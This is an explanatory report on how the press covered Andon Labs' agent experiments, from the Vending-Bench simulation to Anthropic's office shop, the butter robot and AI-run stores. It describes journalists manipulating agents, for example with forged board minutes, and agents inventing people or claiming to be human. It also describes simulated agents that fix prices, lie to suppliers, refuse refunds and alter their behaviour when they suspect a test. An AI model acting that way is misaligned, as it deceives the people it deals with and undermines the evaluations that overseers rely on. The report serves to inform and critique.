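# Media coverage and public reception of Lukas Petersson and Andon Labs' agent experiments

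## The experiments and how news of them spread

Andon Labs is a San Francisco start-up that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses and machines and publishes the results. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without being told each one. Since February 2025 the company has tested agents on a simulated vending machine, a shop in an office, a robot vacuum, a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Journalists and social media users have treated the results as comedy, as proof that agents are not ready for real work, as a warning about jobs and safety, and as publicity. The disagreement stems partly from what each experiment measured and who first told reporters about it.

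Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded Andon Labs in 2023, and it joined the Winter 2024 batch of Y Combinator, which invests in and trains young companies. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, lists a team of ten and the slogan "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". That is an odd slogan for a firm that presents itself as a safety evaluator, because it means that no person approves or can stop the AI system's decisions. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, Backlund told the podcast host Nathan Labenz that the founders began by testing models for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to gather resources over a long period. He said a vending machine was a simple business in which to look for that ability.

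### Five experiments in fourteen months

The first vending machine was simulated. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a machine with a $2 daily fee. The agent had to find suppliers, email them orders, get the machine stocked, set prices and collect the cash. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from price, weekday, season and weather. A run stopped after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's final net worth, including cash and unsold stock.

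Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic, had the highest average, $2,217.93, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Every model had runs that failed. The human comparison figure, $844.05, comes from one person who played for five hours with no prior knowledge of the task.

Project Vend moved the idea into Anthropic's San Francisco office, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' employees restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler, though nobody told the model this. Claudius was told to make a profit but lost money, partly because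 Anthropic's staff talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes below cost. TIME reported that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 at the start to just under $800 at the end. Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius".

In October 2025, *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could control a wheeled robot, built on a vacuum-cleaner base, to fetch butter in an office. The model received camera images and a map, and chose among simple actions such as driving, rotating, docking and sending a message. The team scored the whole delivery and, separately, five parts of the job: finding the packages, working out which one held butter, noticing that the customer had moved, waiting for confirmation of pick-up, and planning a long route. Three people who did not know the layout drove the same robot through a web interface and averaged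 95%. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 40%.

Each model tried each task only five times, so 40% means twelve successes in thirty attempts, and Claude Opus 4.1, in second place with 37%, had one fewer. The gap between people and models is much too wide for the small sample to matter, but the ranking of the models is less certain. No model ever detected that the customer had moved, a task the human operators got right every time.

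Two real businesses followed in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, handed it to a Claude-based agent called Luna, and told it to turn a profit. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna chose the concept, set the prices, found the stock, hired the staff and commissioned a muralist. The shop, a boutique called Andon Market, sells books, games, candles and art prints. The second business is a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) dates the café's start to 18 April and reports that Mona set the menu and handles ordering, finances and supplier contracts, while people make the coffee. In a talk at AI Engineer (2026), a developers' conference, Petersson reported that the café was down about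 $6,000 before fixed costs.

### How the stories reached the public

News of the Vending-Bench paper spread largely through one anecdote. In a failing run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to close its business, saw that the daily fee was still leaving its account and emailed the FBI about it. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that this "got kind of viral". The paper also found that the same model could do very well in one run and collapse in the next, but this was less quotable.

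Project Vend reached the public through Anthropic. The company gave TIME the research before publishing it, and Billy Perrigo's article quotes two of its employees: Daniel Freeman, a member of technical staff, and Kevin Troy of the frontier red team, which tests models for dangers. The article describes Andon Labs as "an AI company that built the experiment's infrastructure" but quotes nobody from Andon Labs and no outside experts. Perrigo opened with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could wipe out nearly half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and presented the shop as a test of that forecast. Many other outlets worked from Anthropic's blog post, which supplied the incidents, a chart of the losses and a likely cause for many of the failures. Anthropic was frank about how badly its model had done, but the coverage also passed on the company's own judgement that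 most of the mistakes looked fixable.

Vending-Bench reached a much larger audience less than two weeks later, on 9 July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI showed Grok 4's score on it during the model's launch livestream, with Petersson as a guest. Buntz (2025) reported in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* that Grok 4 had reached twice the net worth of its rivals, and that Musk joked that a million vending machines would bring in $4.7 billion a year. That figure is the model's score of $4,694.15 times a million.

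After the livestream, the benchmark was better known than the company. Buntz credited the test to "Handle Labs", and the marketing news site PPC Land credited it to "end labs"; both look like mishearings of the livestream. PPC Land also presented the score as independent verification. Andon Labs did run the test, but xAI chose to show it, and by August xAI had an Andon Labs vending machine in its offices. The Limitless Podcast told listeners that Grok 4 was "selling vending machines better than humans", which misdescribes the task. The only human score in the original paper came from one volunteer.

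Google did much the same in November. Its launch post for Gemini 3, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, cited the model's first place on Vending-Bench 2 as evidence that it plans better over long periods. This second version runs for a full simulated year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, says the new test adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, and counts only the money in the bank at the end. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable, though both are in dollars. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* included Gemini 3's score of about $5,500, against $3,800 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, among the notable results, and Sherwood News mentioned the vending machine in its headline.

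AI companies did use the scores to sell models, and press coverage followed. It is harder to tell how much fame the launches added, because Project Vend had made the vending machine famous only days before the first one. In August 2025 Labenz introduced the founders as "AI famous" and mentioned both the machines and the livestream. After that, the press covered the leaderboard even without a launch event. In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had taken the lead, though it described Vending-Bench 2 as newly released, three months after Google had advertised with it. In August Vending Times covered a contest between three newer models for the vending trade in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), which drew on another outlet's report. Researchers took up the idea too. *AutoVend* (2026), an October paper on another such test, lists five other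 benchmarks from 2026 in which agents run shops.

With Butter-Bench, Andon Labs became the subject of the coverage. *The Experiment That Left Claude Needing 'Robot Therapy'*, in Perrigo's newsletter for TIME, offered what it called an exclusive early look and introduced the company as the one behind the Claude vending machine. It warned that the sample was small and noted that robotics companies do not steer their machines with a language model alone. The headline referred to an episode outside the scored results, the written breakdown of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, that could not dock to its charger.

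Petersson also presented the work directly to readers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He posted it as lukaspetersson under the title *Our LLM-controlled office robot can't pass butter*, and three days later the post had 226 points. He told readers that the point of putting models into real settings was to find out what they can do and "what can go wrong". The first commenter pointed readers to the pages with the breakdown. TechCrunch, a technology news site, then interviewed him about the robot.

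According to the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, Andon Labs issued a press release telling local media that the new shop's manager was an AI. The company's own blog post followed on 9 April 2026. Local coverage came quickly, and some of it was second-hand. Hoodline's *Cow Hollow Corner Store Lets Robot Boss Hire The Human Help* (2026) drew on NBC Bay Area and is labelled as AI-assisted. Then reporters began to visit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes "mediocre home decor" and a human store lead, Felix Johnson. Bloomberg published *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). For Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, reporters put their questions to Luna, the AI system being tested. Andon Market's website advertises a place on the front page of The New York Times, along with coverage by USA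 Today, NBC News and the local station KRON4.

News of the café spread farther, helped by news agency photographs. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) ran an AFP picture of Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, talking to the agent, and *Meet Mona*, in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, used an Associated Press picture. Others, including the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, took their material directly from the company. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) quoted Andon Labs' account of the agent ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, listed the café in its public log of AI incidents as *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026).

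By June, Petersson was the person reporters quoted. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered his appearance before chief operating officers at a Fortune conference and a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trip up an Andon Labs agent, but its headline begins with Anthropic. Axios likewise called the San Francisco shop "Anthropic-backed", although Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the two workers.

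The main coverage, with the source each outlet worked from, runs as follows.

| Date | Coverage | Source of the material |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | TIME on Project Vend | Advance copy from Anthropic; Freeman and Troy |
| 10 July 2025 | Buntz on the Grok 4 launch | xAI's livestream |
| 16 August 2025 | The Cognitive Revolution | Interview with both founders |
| 28 October 2025 | TIME on Butter-Bench | Early look at the results |
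| November 2025 | Sherwood News on Gemini 3 | Google's launch; Andon Labs' test description |
| December 2025 | The Wall Street Journal on a vending agent in its newsroom | Its own trial |
| February 2026 | Futurism on Claude Opus 4.6 | Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard |
| April 2026 | The New York Times, front page, on Andon Market | Listed on the shop's website |
| 20 April 2026 | Axios on Andon Market | Visit to the shop |
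| 23 April 2026 | Bloomberg on Andon Market | Bloomberg's own report |
| 29 April 2026 | Business Today on the café; OECD log entry | News desk report; AI-generated summary |
| 5 May 2026 | Willison on the café | Andon Labs' blog post |
| 2 June 2026 | Lichtenberg in Fortune | Petersson on stage; the magazine's own trial |
| 3 August 2026 | Vending Times on competing agents | A report by AI Insider |
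| October 2026 | *AutoVend* | Research paper citing Vending-Bench |

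## Coverage as comedy and as proof that agents are not ready

Many of the first reports on Project Vend treated it as a funny story with a lesson about AI's limits. VentureBeat's *Can AI run a physical shop?* described the results as "gloriously, hilariously bad", TechCrunch wrote that "hilarity ensued", and Tom's Hardware titled its report *Anthropic’s AI utterly fails at running a business*. In *Anthropic Let an AI Agent Run a Small Shop*, published on the technology news site Futurism, Al-Sibai wrote that the shop seemed to show "just how bad AI is at managing things in the real world".

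The jokes had a serious argument behind them. In The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's frontier red team, said the company chose a vending machine because it is the simplest real version of a business. The article also noted that 2025 was supposed to be the year agents did people's work for them. That expectation looked premature if a leading model could not sell snacks to office workers at a profit.

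Before the shop became public, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, had argued that nobody can build a reliable agent without first solving hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false. He argued that an agent also needs common sense and the ability to work out what people intend. Claudius fell short on all three within a month.

### The cubes and the blazer

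The best-known failure began when an Anthropic employee light-heartedly asked Claudius for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Colleagues made similar requests, the cubes became an office meme, and Claudius began describing "specialty metal items" as a product line. It ordered about 40 cubes, quoted prices without checking what they had cost, sold most of them at a loss, and gave one away. Anthropic traced the steepest fall in the shop's net worth to this purchase.

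Nobody seems to have caused the second famous episode on purpose. On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, although nobody named Sarah worked there. When an employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

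The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius sent a string of emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes describe a meeting that never took place, in which security said someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

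Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes* slightly exaggerated Anthropic's account. It said the agent tried to fire its human workers, whereas Anthropic had described a threat to change restocking services. It also said Claudius described the blazer to security guards, whereas in Anthropic's text it was talking to customers. The article told anyone worried about their corner shop to "rest easy" for now, but also reported Anthropic's view that better tools and prompts would fix many of the mistakes. Al-Sibai was more scornful, remarking that most companies would have scrapped Claudius after such an episode.

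Anthropic never found the cause, but it admitted that parts of the set-up were deceptive. Claudius had been told that it was using email when its messages were going through Slack. One commenter in an online discussion complained that Anthropic had published only an excerpt of the agent's instructions and none of the notes the agent kept for itself. The objection is fair, because a false belief that lasted overnight may well have been recorded in those notes.

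### The agent that wrote to the FBI

The simulated agent's appeal to the FBI began with a misread delivery date, a more ordinary cause than most retellings suggest. Backlund and Petersson found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the mistake in its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days. The supplier's email gave the day the goods would arrive. That morning, the agent assumed they had been delivered and told its helper program to load the machine before they had arrived.

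The agent searched for a support team that did not exist, sent urgent messages to an imaginary executive team and declared the business closed. A person would have waited a few hours or checked the stock again. The simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, so the agent addressed a report of "automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It kept receiving automatic messages to continue its mission, and replied that the business was dead, and later that the laws of physics ruled out the business's existence.

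CBS's *60 Minutes* did retell this in November 2025. Its online companion piece, *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, made clear that the episode was simulated and that nobody received the emails. But it attributed the emails to Claudius, the agent that later ran Anthropic's shop on a newer model, and left out the delivery date. Graham told interviewer Anderson Cooper that the agent had "a sense of moral responsibility", and Cooper added moral outrage. The paper gives little reason to describe the agent this way. Models from OpenAI and Google made the same mistake about deliveries, and they gave up or stopped using their tools properly without contacting the police.

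CBS also left out how well the same model could do. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked its stock and bestsellers and worked out that sales rose at weekends, a pattern the human player missed. The FBI run is therefore better evidence of unreliability than of incompetence. A business owner would still have reason to worry, because they could not have known in advance which run they would get.

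### Three weeks in a newsroom

Journalists who ran the experiment themselves made the fullest case for the sceptics. In mid-November 2025 Anthropic offered The Wall Street Journal a vending operation, and the columnist Joanna Stern agreed to stock it. At first only a handful of colleagues could message the agent, and it refused to order PlayStations, cigarettes or underwear. Stern later opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists.

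Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It responded by announcing a two-hour giveaway called the "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All". Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then invented a company rule and ordered it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. At about the same time, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red. The headline put the loss at "hundreds of dollars", perhaps because the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

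This first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that had already failed in Anthropic's office that spring. Stern had to approve each purchase, so presumably she, as well as the agent, approved the PlayStation and the fish.

After a week Anthropic switched to a second version, with the newer Sonnet 4.5 and a supervising agent called Seymour Cash. The two agents ended the giveaway and held their prices for a while. Long came back with a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour Cash's authority. Claudius warned Seymour Cash that the minutes looked fabricated and called them an attempted fraud, and Seymour Cash demanded confirmation from named members of staff. After more discussion, the agents accepted the board's decision and made everything free again.

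The newer agents spotted the forgery and gave in anyway, which is stronger evidence than the fish that agents are not ready. A reader commenting on the newsletter Second Thoughts described the same weakness in agents generally, saying that an agent can recognise that a discount is unwise and still fail to act on what it knows.

Anthropic and Andon Labs told the Journal that Claudius's context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, may have filled up, making it easier for Claudius to lose track of its goals and rules. Andon Labs' own simulation gives this explanation only limited support. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's memory filled with the day it stopped making sales and found almost no correlation (0.167). But nobody in the simulation argued with the agent, and in the newsroom sustained argument may have done more damage than the quantity of text.

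Readers disagreed about how funny this was. The newsletter NextDraft's *Bottom of the News* ran the story as light relief. FlowingData, a blog about statistics and charts, assumed that Anthropic had known what would happen, "which makes it a little less amusing". An official log of AI harms also includes the trial. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) classed it as an incident because the agent's pricing had led directly to a financial loss. The Museum of Failure made Project Vend an exhibit, *Anthropic Project Vend*.

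### The robot that could not dock

Coverage of Butter-Bench focused even more on a single episode. TechCrunch's headline described the robot as "channeling Robin Williams". As the robot's battery ran down, the model controlling it produced pages of mock error messages, a self-diagnosis of "docking anxiety" and new words to a song from the musical *Cats*. One online commenter wanted to name the phenomenon after Marvin, Douglas Adams's depressed robot.

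Sharrock and colleagues report that the episode happened in an early development phase, when the charging dock malfunctioned while the battery was running out. The model was Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is not among the six models in the results. At first it responded sensibly, reporting the failed attempt and recommending that someone check the dock. But the only reply it ever got was the same instruction to dock again, and the theatrical passages came after about twenty attempts. The team could not reproduce the breakdown in newer models; Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis.

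The most dramatic version, Tangermann's *Researchers “Embodied” an LLM Into a Robot Vacuum*, another Futurism article, left out most of these facts. It opened with the breakdown, said that it came after the model was "simply" asked to dock, and never named the model. It then ranked five newer models by performance, so a reader could easily assume one of them had broken down. It also gave 40% as the robot's average success rate, when that was the best model's score. Its paragraph on Project Vend accused the agent of trying to rip off Andon Labs' staff by charging $3 for a Coke Zero that a nearby store sold for less. In Anthropic's account, the customers were Anthropic's employees, and the cheaper source was the staff fridge next to the shop, where Coke Zero was free.

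Other outlets were more careful. TIME (2025) named Claude Sonnet 3.5 and described the breakdown after the main results, though it did not mention that it fell outside the benchmark. eWeek's *Glimpse Into the Chaotic Mind of an AI-Powered Vacuum* came closest to the paper, naming the model, mentioning the broken charger and calling the breakdown a "bizarre side event".

Sceptics had better material in the ordinary results. Grok 4 reported that it had delivered the butter and drove to its dock six seconds later, without waiting for anyone to take it. Claude Opus 4.1 tentatively identified the right bag, but lost its bearings when it turned to get a better view. The team attributed its good score on long routes, 60%, to luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line with no regard for walls. In testing, one model moved closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning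 and drove off the edge.

### Customers who wanted it to fail

Neither office shop had ordinary customers. Anthropic wrote that its employees "immediately tried to get it to misbehave", and Al-Sibai conceded this in an otherwise scathing article. Willison focused his commentary on it. His first thought on reading about the set-up was "what about gullibility?", and he asked who would not be tempted to trick a machine into giving away tungsten. Graham praised the Journal's staff as the most eloquent red teamers he had seen.

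Few customers would spend hours talking a shop into bankruptcy for fun, and most human shopkeepers can walk away from the conversation. The discounts, the cubes and the free PlayStation therefore show how an agent copes with determined pranksters, but they are a poor guide to how much it would lose in a normal month. These losses are still a reason not to use such an agent unsupervised, since real businesses do meet fraudsters, who have more to gain than pranksters.

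Trickery cannot explain every failure, though. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told people to send payments to an account it had invented. It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, and when one of them pointed out that they were 99% of its customers, it agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. "Not ready" is a fair judgement of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the spring of 2025.

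### Later trials

It holds up less well as a judgement on agents in general. In *Project Vend: Phase two*, published on the same day as the Journal's article, Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. The shop now used newer models and had software for tracking customers, a record of what each item had cost, and branches in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Even some types of tungsten cube made a profit once Andon Labs had bought a laser engraver and a separate agent had taken over custom merchandise.

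Seymour Cash, the supervising agent, was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. On some nights, it and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

Part of the improvement may have come from the customers. Anthropic acknowledged that its staff had grown tired of pressing for deals, which would have helped profits under any model. Staff who kept pressing could still lead the agents into bad decisions. Claudius offered a staff member a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and both agents were ready to sign an onion contract of a kind banned by a 1958 law. In each case another employee had to step in. People also still checked every purchase, so the profits do not show that the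 shop could run itself.

In the trial at Fortune in June 2026, Lichtenberg reported, the agent, Vendo, had to obtain supplies for conference attendees while the magazine's journalists tried to break it. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel notepaper that named senior colleagues and presented a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it. Vendo also refused to buy firearms, but Claudius had turned down orders for sensitive items a year earlier, so the refusal is limited evidence of progress.

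With dozens of requests arriving at once, the agent lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the event. The goods arrived just in time. Petersson said the agent is very good at a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel.

These trials differ in too many ways to form a single line of progress.

| Trial | Model | Customers | Set-up | Result |
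|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic staff | One agent | Lost money |
| Wall Street Journal, first version | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Nearly 70 journalists | One agent; a person approved purchases | Prices at zero; more than $1,000 in the red |
| Wall Street Journal, second version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same journalists | Supervising agent; orders up to $80 without approval | Accepted a forged board decision |
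| Project Vend, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Anthropic staff in three cities | Supervising agent, better tools; a person checked purchases | Few loss-making weeks |
| Fortune, June 2026 | Claude, version not given | About 25 journalists | Supplies for one event | Rejected a forged letter; lost track of orders |

Sonnet 4.5 ran both the Journal's second version and the later part of phase two at Anthropic, which is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It mostly made money at Anthropic, where staff had grown tired of the experiment, but gave everything away at the Journal, where the newsroom was new to it.

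Press descriptions changed more slowly than the agents did. In 2026 Futurism still presented the vending machine as a test that AI models could not pass without going "comically off the rails". Fortune (2026) advertised its session with Petersson by recalling a machine that went "hilariously off the rails", though it also promised "real insights".

Newer models have repeatedly raised the top Vending-Bench score since the first paper. A higher average does not prove that an agent is ready, because the model that wrote to the FBI also had the best average at the time. Backlund and Petersson wrote in their paper that they would consider the test solved only when models earn a lot with little difference between runs. Butter-Bench's 40% result dates from October 2025 and does not cover models released since.

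## Coverage as a warning about work and safety

Other reporters took the same failures as a warning, because an agent that runs a shop badly in 2025 may run one well a year or two later. TIME opened its article on Project Vend with Dario Amodei's forecast of job losses and wrote that if Claude could run the shop, "the jobs apocalypse might arrive sooner" than he had predicted. Claude could not, but the article ended with Anthropic's view that AI middle managers are "plausibly on the horizon", since an AI manager would only need to match human performance at a lower cost.

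Anthropic expected agents to compete on cost "in some cases", a qualification that TIME's quotation left out. Anthropic also did not know whether AI managers would replace existing jobs or create new kinds of business.

Anthropic joked about the project, captioning a picture of the shop "The future as a mini-fridge", but it wanted to learn whether a model could work for days or weeks without human help. Models that can't are less useful to the economy. Anthropic also worried that if models could work this way, criminals might use a profitable agent to fund their activities, more capable systems might gather resources without human oversight, and many agents built on similar models might go wrong at once.

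Amodei's forecast about jobs has not come true so far. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no material rise in US unemployment from AI. Amodei had allowed up to five years, so it is too early to call him wrong. The experiment involved a single fridge that lost money, which is weak evidence for or against a forecast about the whole economy.

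The trend in scores is better evidence. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had averaged $15,515 on Vending-Bench 2, nearly three times Gemini 3's leading score of the previous November. Results with real money are far less impressive. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up and run real businesses. Early results include Santa Picked Up, which lost $177 on four sales, and Same Day Funeral Programs, which lost $503 on two.

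### From giving things away to cheating

Claudius lost money partly by being too generous. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported almost the opposite problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in the simulation. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, summarised the findings. The agent avoided paying refunds and, in its end-of-year review, listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies. It also got a 40% price cut from a supplier after falsely saying that it bought from nobody else.

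Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.6 in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. According to Inc., its rivals ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 proposed that everyone charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers and, as Futurism reported, denied this several simulated months later.

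Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* described a "concerning trend" across three Anthropic models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but found that Opus 4.8 had dropped most of the bad behaviour. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the behaviour came back in the next model.

| Model | Conduct in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview | Formed price cartels, lied about refunds, used control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices |
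| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices, but less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | Lied to a supplier; formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejected collusion about thirty times; lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
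| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one case that is hard to excuse as forgetfulness, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 per soda and, thirteen steps later, told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, which that supplier then matched.

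The July 2026 contest between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 produced the most elaborate story. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) retold TechCrunch's account in Ukrainian. Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. Management never acted on any report, replying each time only that it might or might not do so.

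TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible breach of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. It also broke 11 truces and paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across six games.

It is hard to blame the agents' lying on their instructions alone. Each agent was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and an honest person might bluff in a game with rules like that. But nobody told the agents to lie, and GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying. The customers were simulated, so no real person was denied a refund, but agents with similar powers also exist outside the simulation. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven real vending machines in company offices, where agents chose the suppliers and set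 the prices.

Press reports differed in how clearly they identified the business as simulated. Vending Times put the word "simulated" in its headline, and TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* used it in the first line of its summary. Miranda's *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana* (2026) had a headline that translates as "An AI ran a business without human supervision and chose to lie, threaten and betray". Someone who read only that headline would think the business was real.

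Futurism went further in a May article on the Stockholm café, which said the agent in Anthropic's office had refused to issue refunds. That detail seems to come from the simulation. Anthropic complained that Claudius gave too much away in the real shop.

Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) asked Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist, whether ChatGPT or Gemini could be lying to its users. He thought it was possible but less likely, because companies put the models people normally use through final rounds of alignment testing. That is only partly reassuring, since Opus 4.6 was also on sale to the public.

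Some models also recognise that they are being tested. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on an Andon Labs post, Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the benchmark's paper and how the benchmark modelled demand. It interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customer complaints as exam questions, placed only small orders, and came twelfth. Because the model was so suspicious, its behaviour, good or bad, is weak evidence of how it would treat real suppliers.

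### The worker who was late

The August 2026 stories covered the firing of a human worker at Andon Market. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presented the dismissal as an early glimpse of what an AI boss could be like. The Star reprinted an Inc. article under the headline *A real-life Terminator* (2026), which likened the shop's AI manager to a killer robot.

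The manager, Luna, had been slow to act. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna's own handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued, but Luna lost track of the handbook. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report in The Decoder, said the agent formally recorded only six of the late arrivals.

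Eventually someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". The agent still recommended a formal warning first and agreed to dismissal only after further prompting, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI store manager fired its first human* that people at the company, which employed the worker, reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

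"AI fires worker" is therefore a loose description. Petersson said a human boss would have acted much sooner, and Andon Labs wrote that the firing was "admittedly one where we had to remind her [the AI] to act". The company still called it the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee, and most headlines repeated that claim. The headline of Pandey (2026), *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, omits the human review, which the summary below it mentions.

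Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, was more sceptical, writing that Luna seemed to have been "led to this decision". Barmann thought the shop was a stunt but also a possible sign of what ordinary businesses would do. The OECD's incident log made the event sound worse than it was. The full title of its machine-written entry, OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), includes "Leading to Financial Losses". The coverage gives no sign that the dismissal cost the shop money, though opening late did cost it sales.

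Andon Labs then replayed the case with other models and found that the most advanced ones would have made the same decision, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant. This result supports the warning better than the dismissal itself does, because it suggests that more capable models are more likely to fire people, though the replay presumably included the human reminders. Reporters disagreed about which model had made the original decision. Stan named Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Luna used when the shop opened, while The Star and TechFeed named Opus 4.8.

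Petersson worried more about later models. He told Inc. that companies were increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals", and that people might not want to live in a future where such models could fire them. Some of Luna's staff were already unhappy, and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quoted workers who called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". Coverage continued into December, when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) reported advocates' alarm about "robo-bosses".

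### A café both failing and booming

In May 2026, news outlets disagreed about whether the Stockholm café was collapsing or thriving. Brooks (2026) reported for the Associated Press on 11 May, in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish*, that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Brooks added that much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs.

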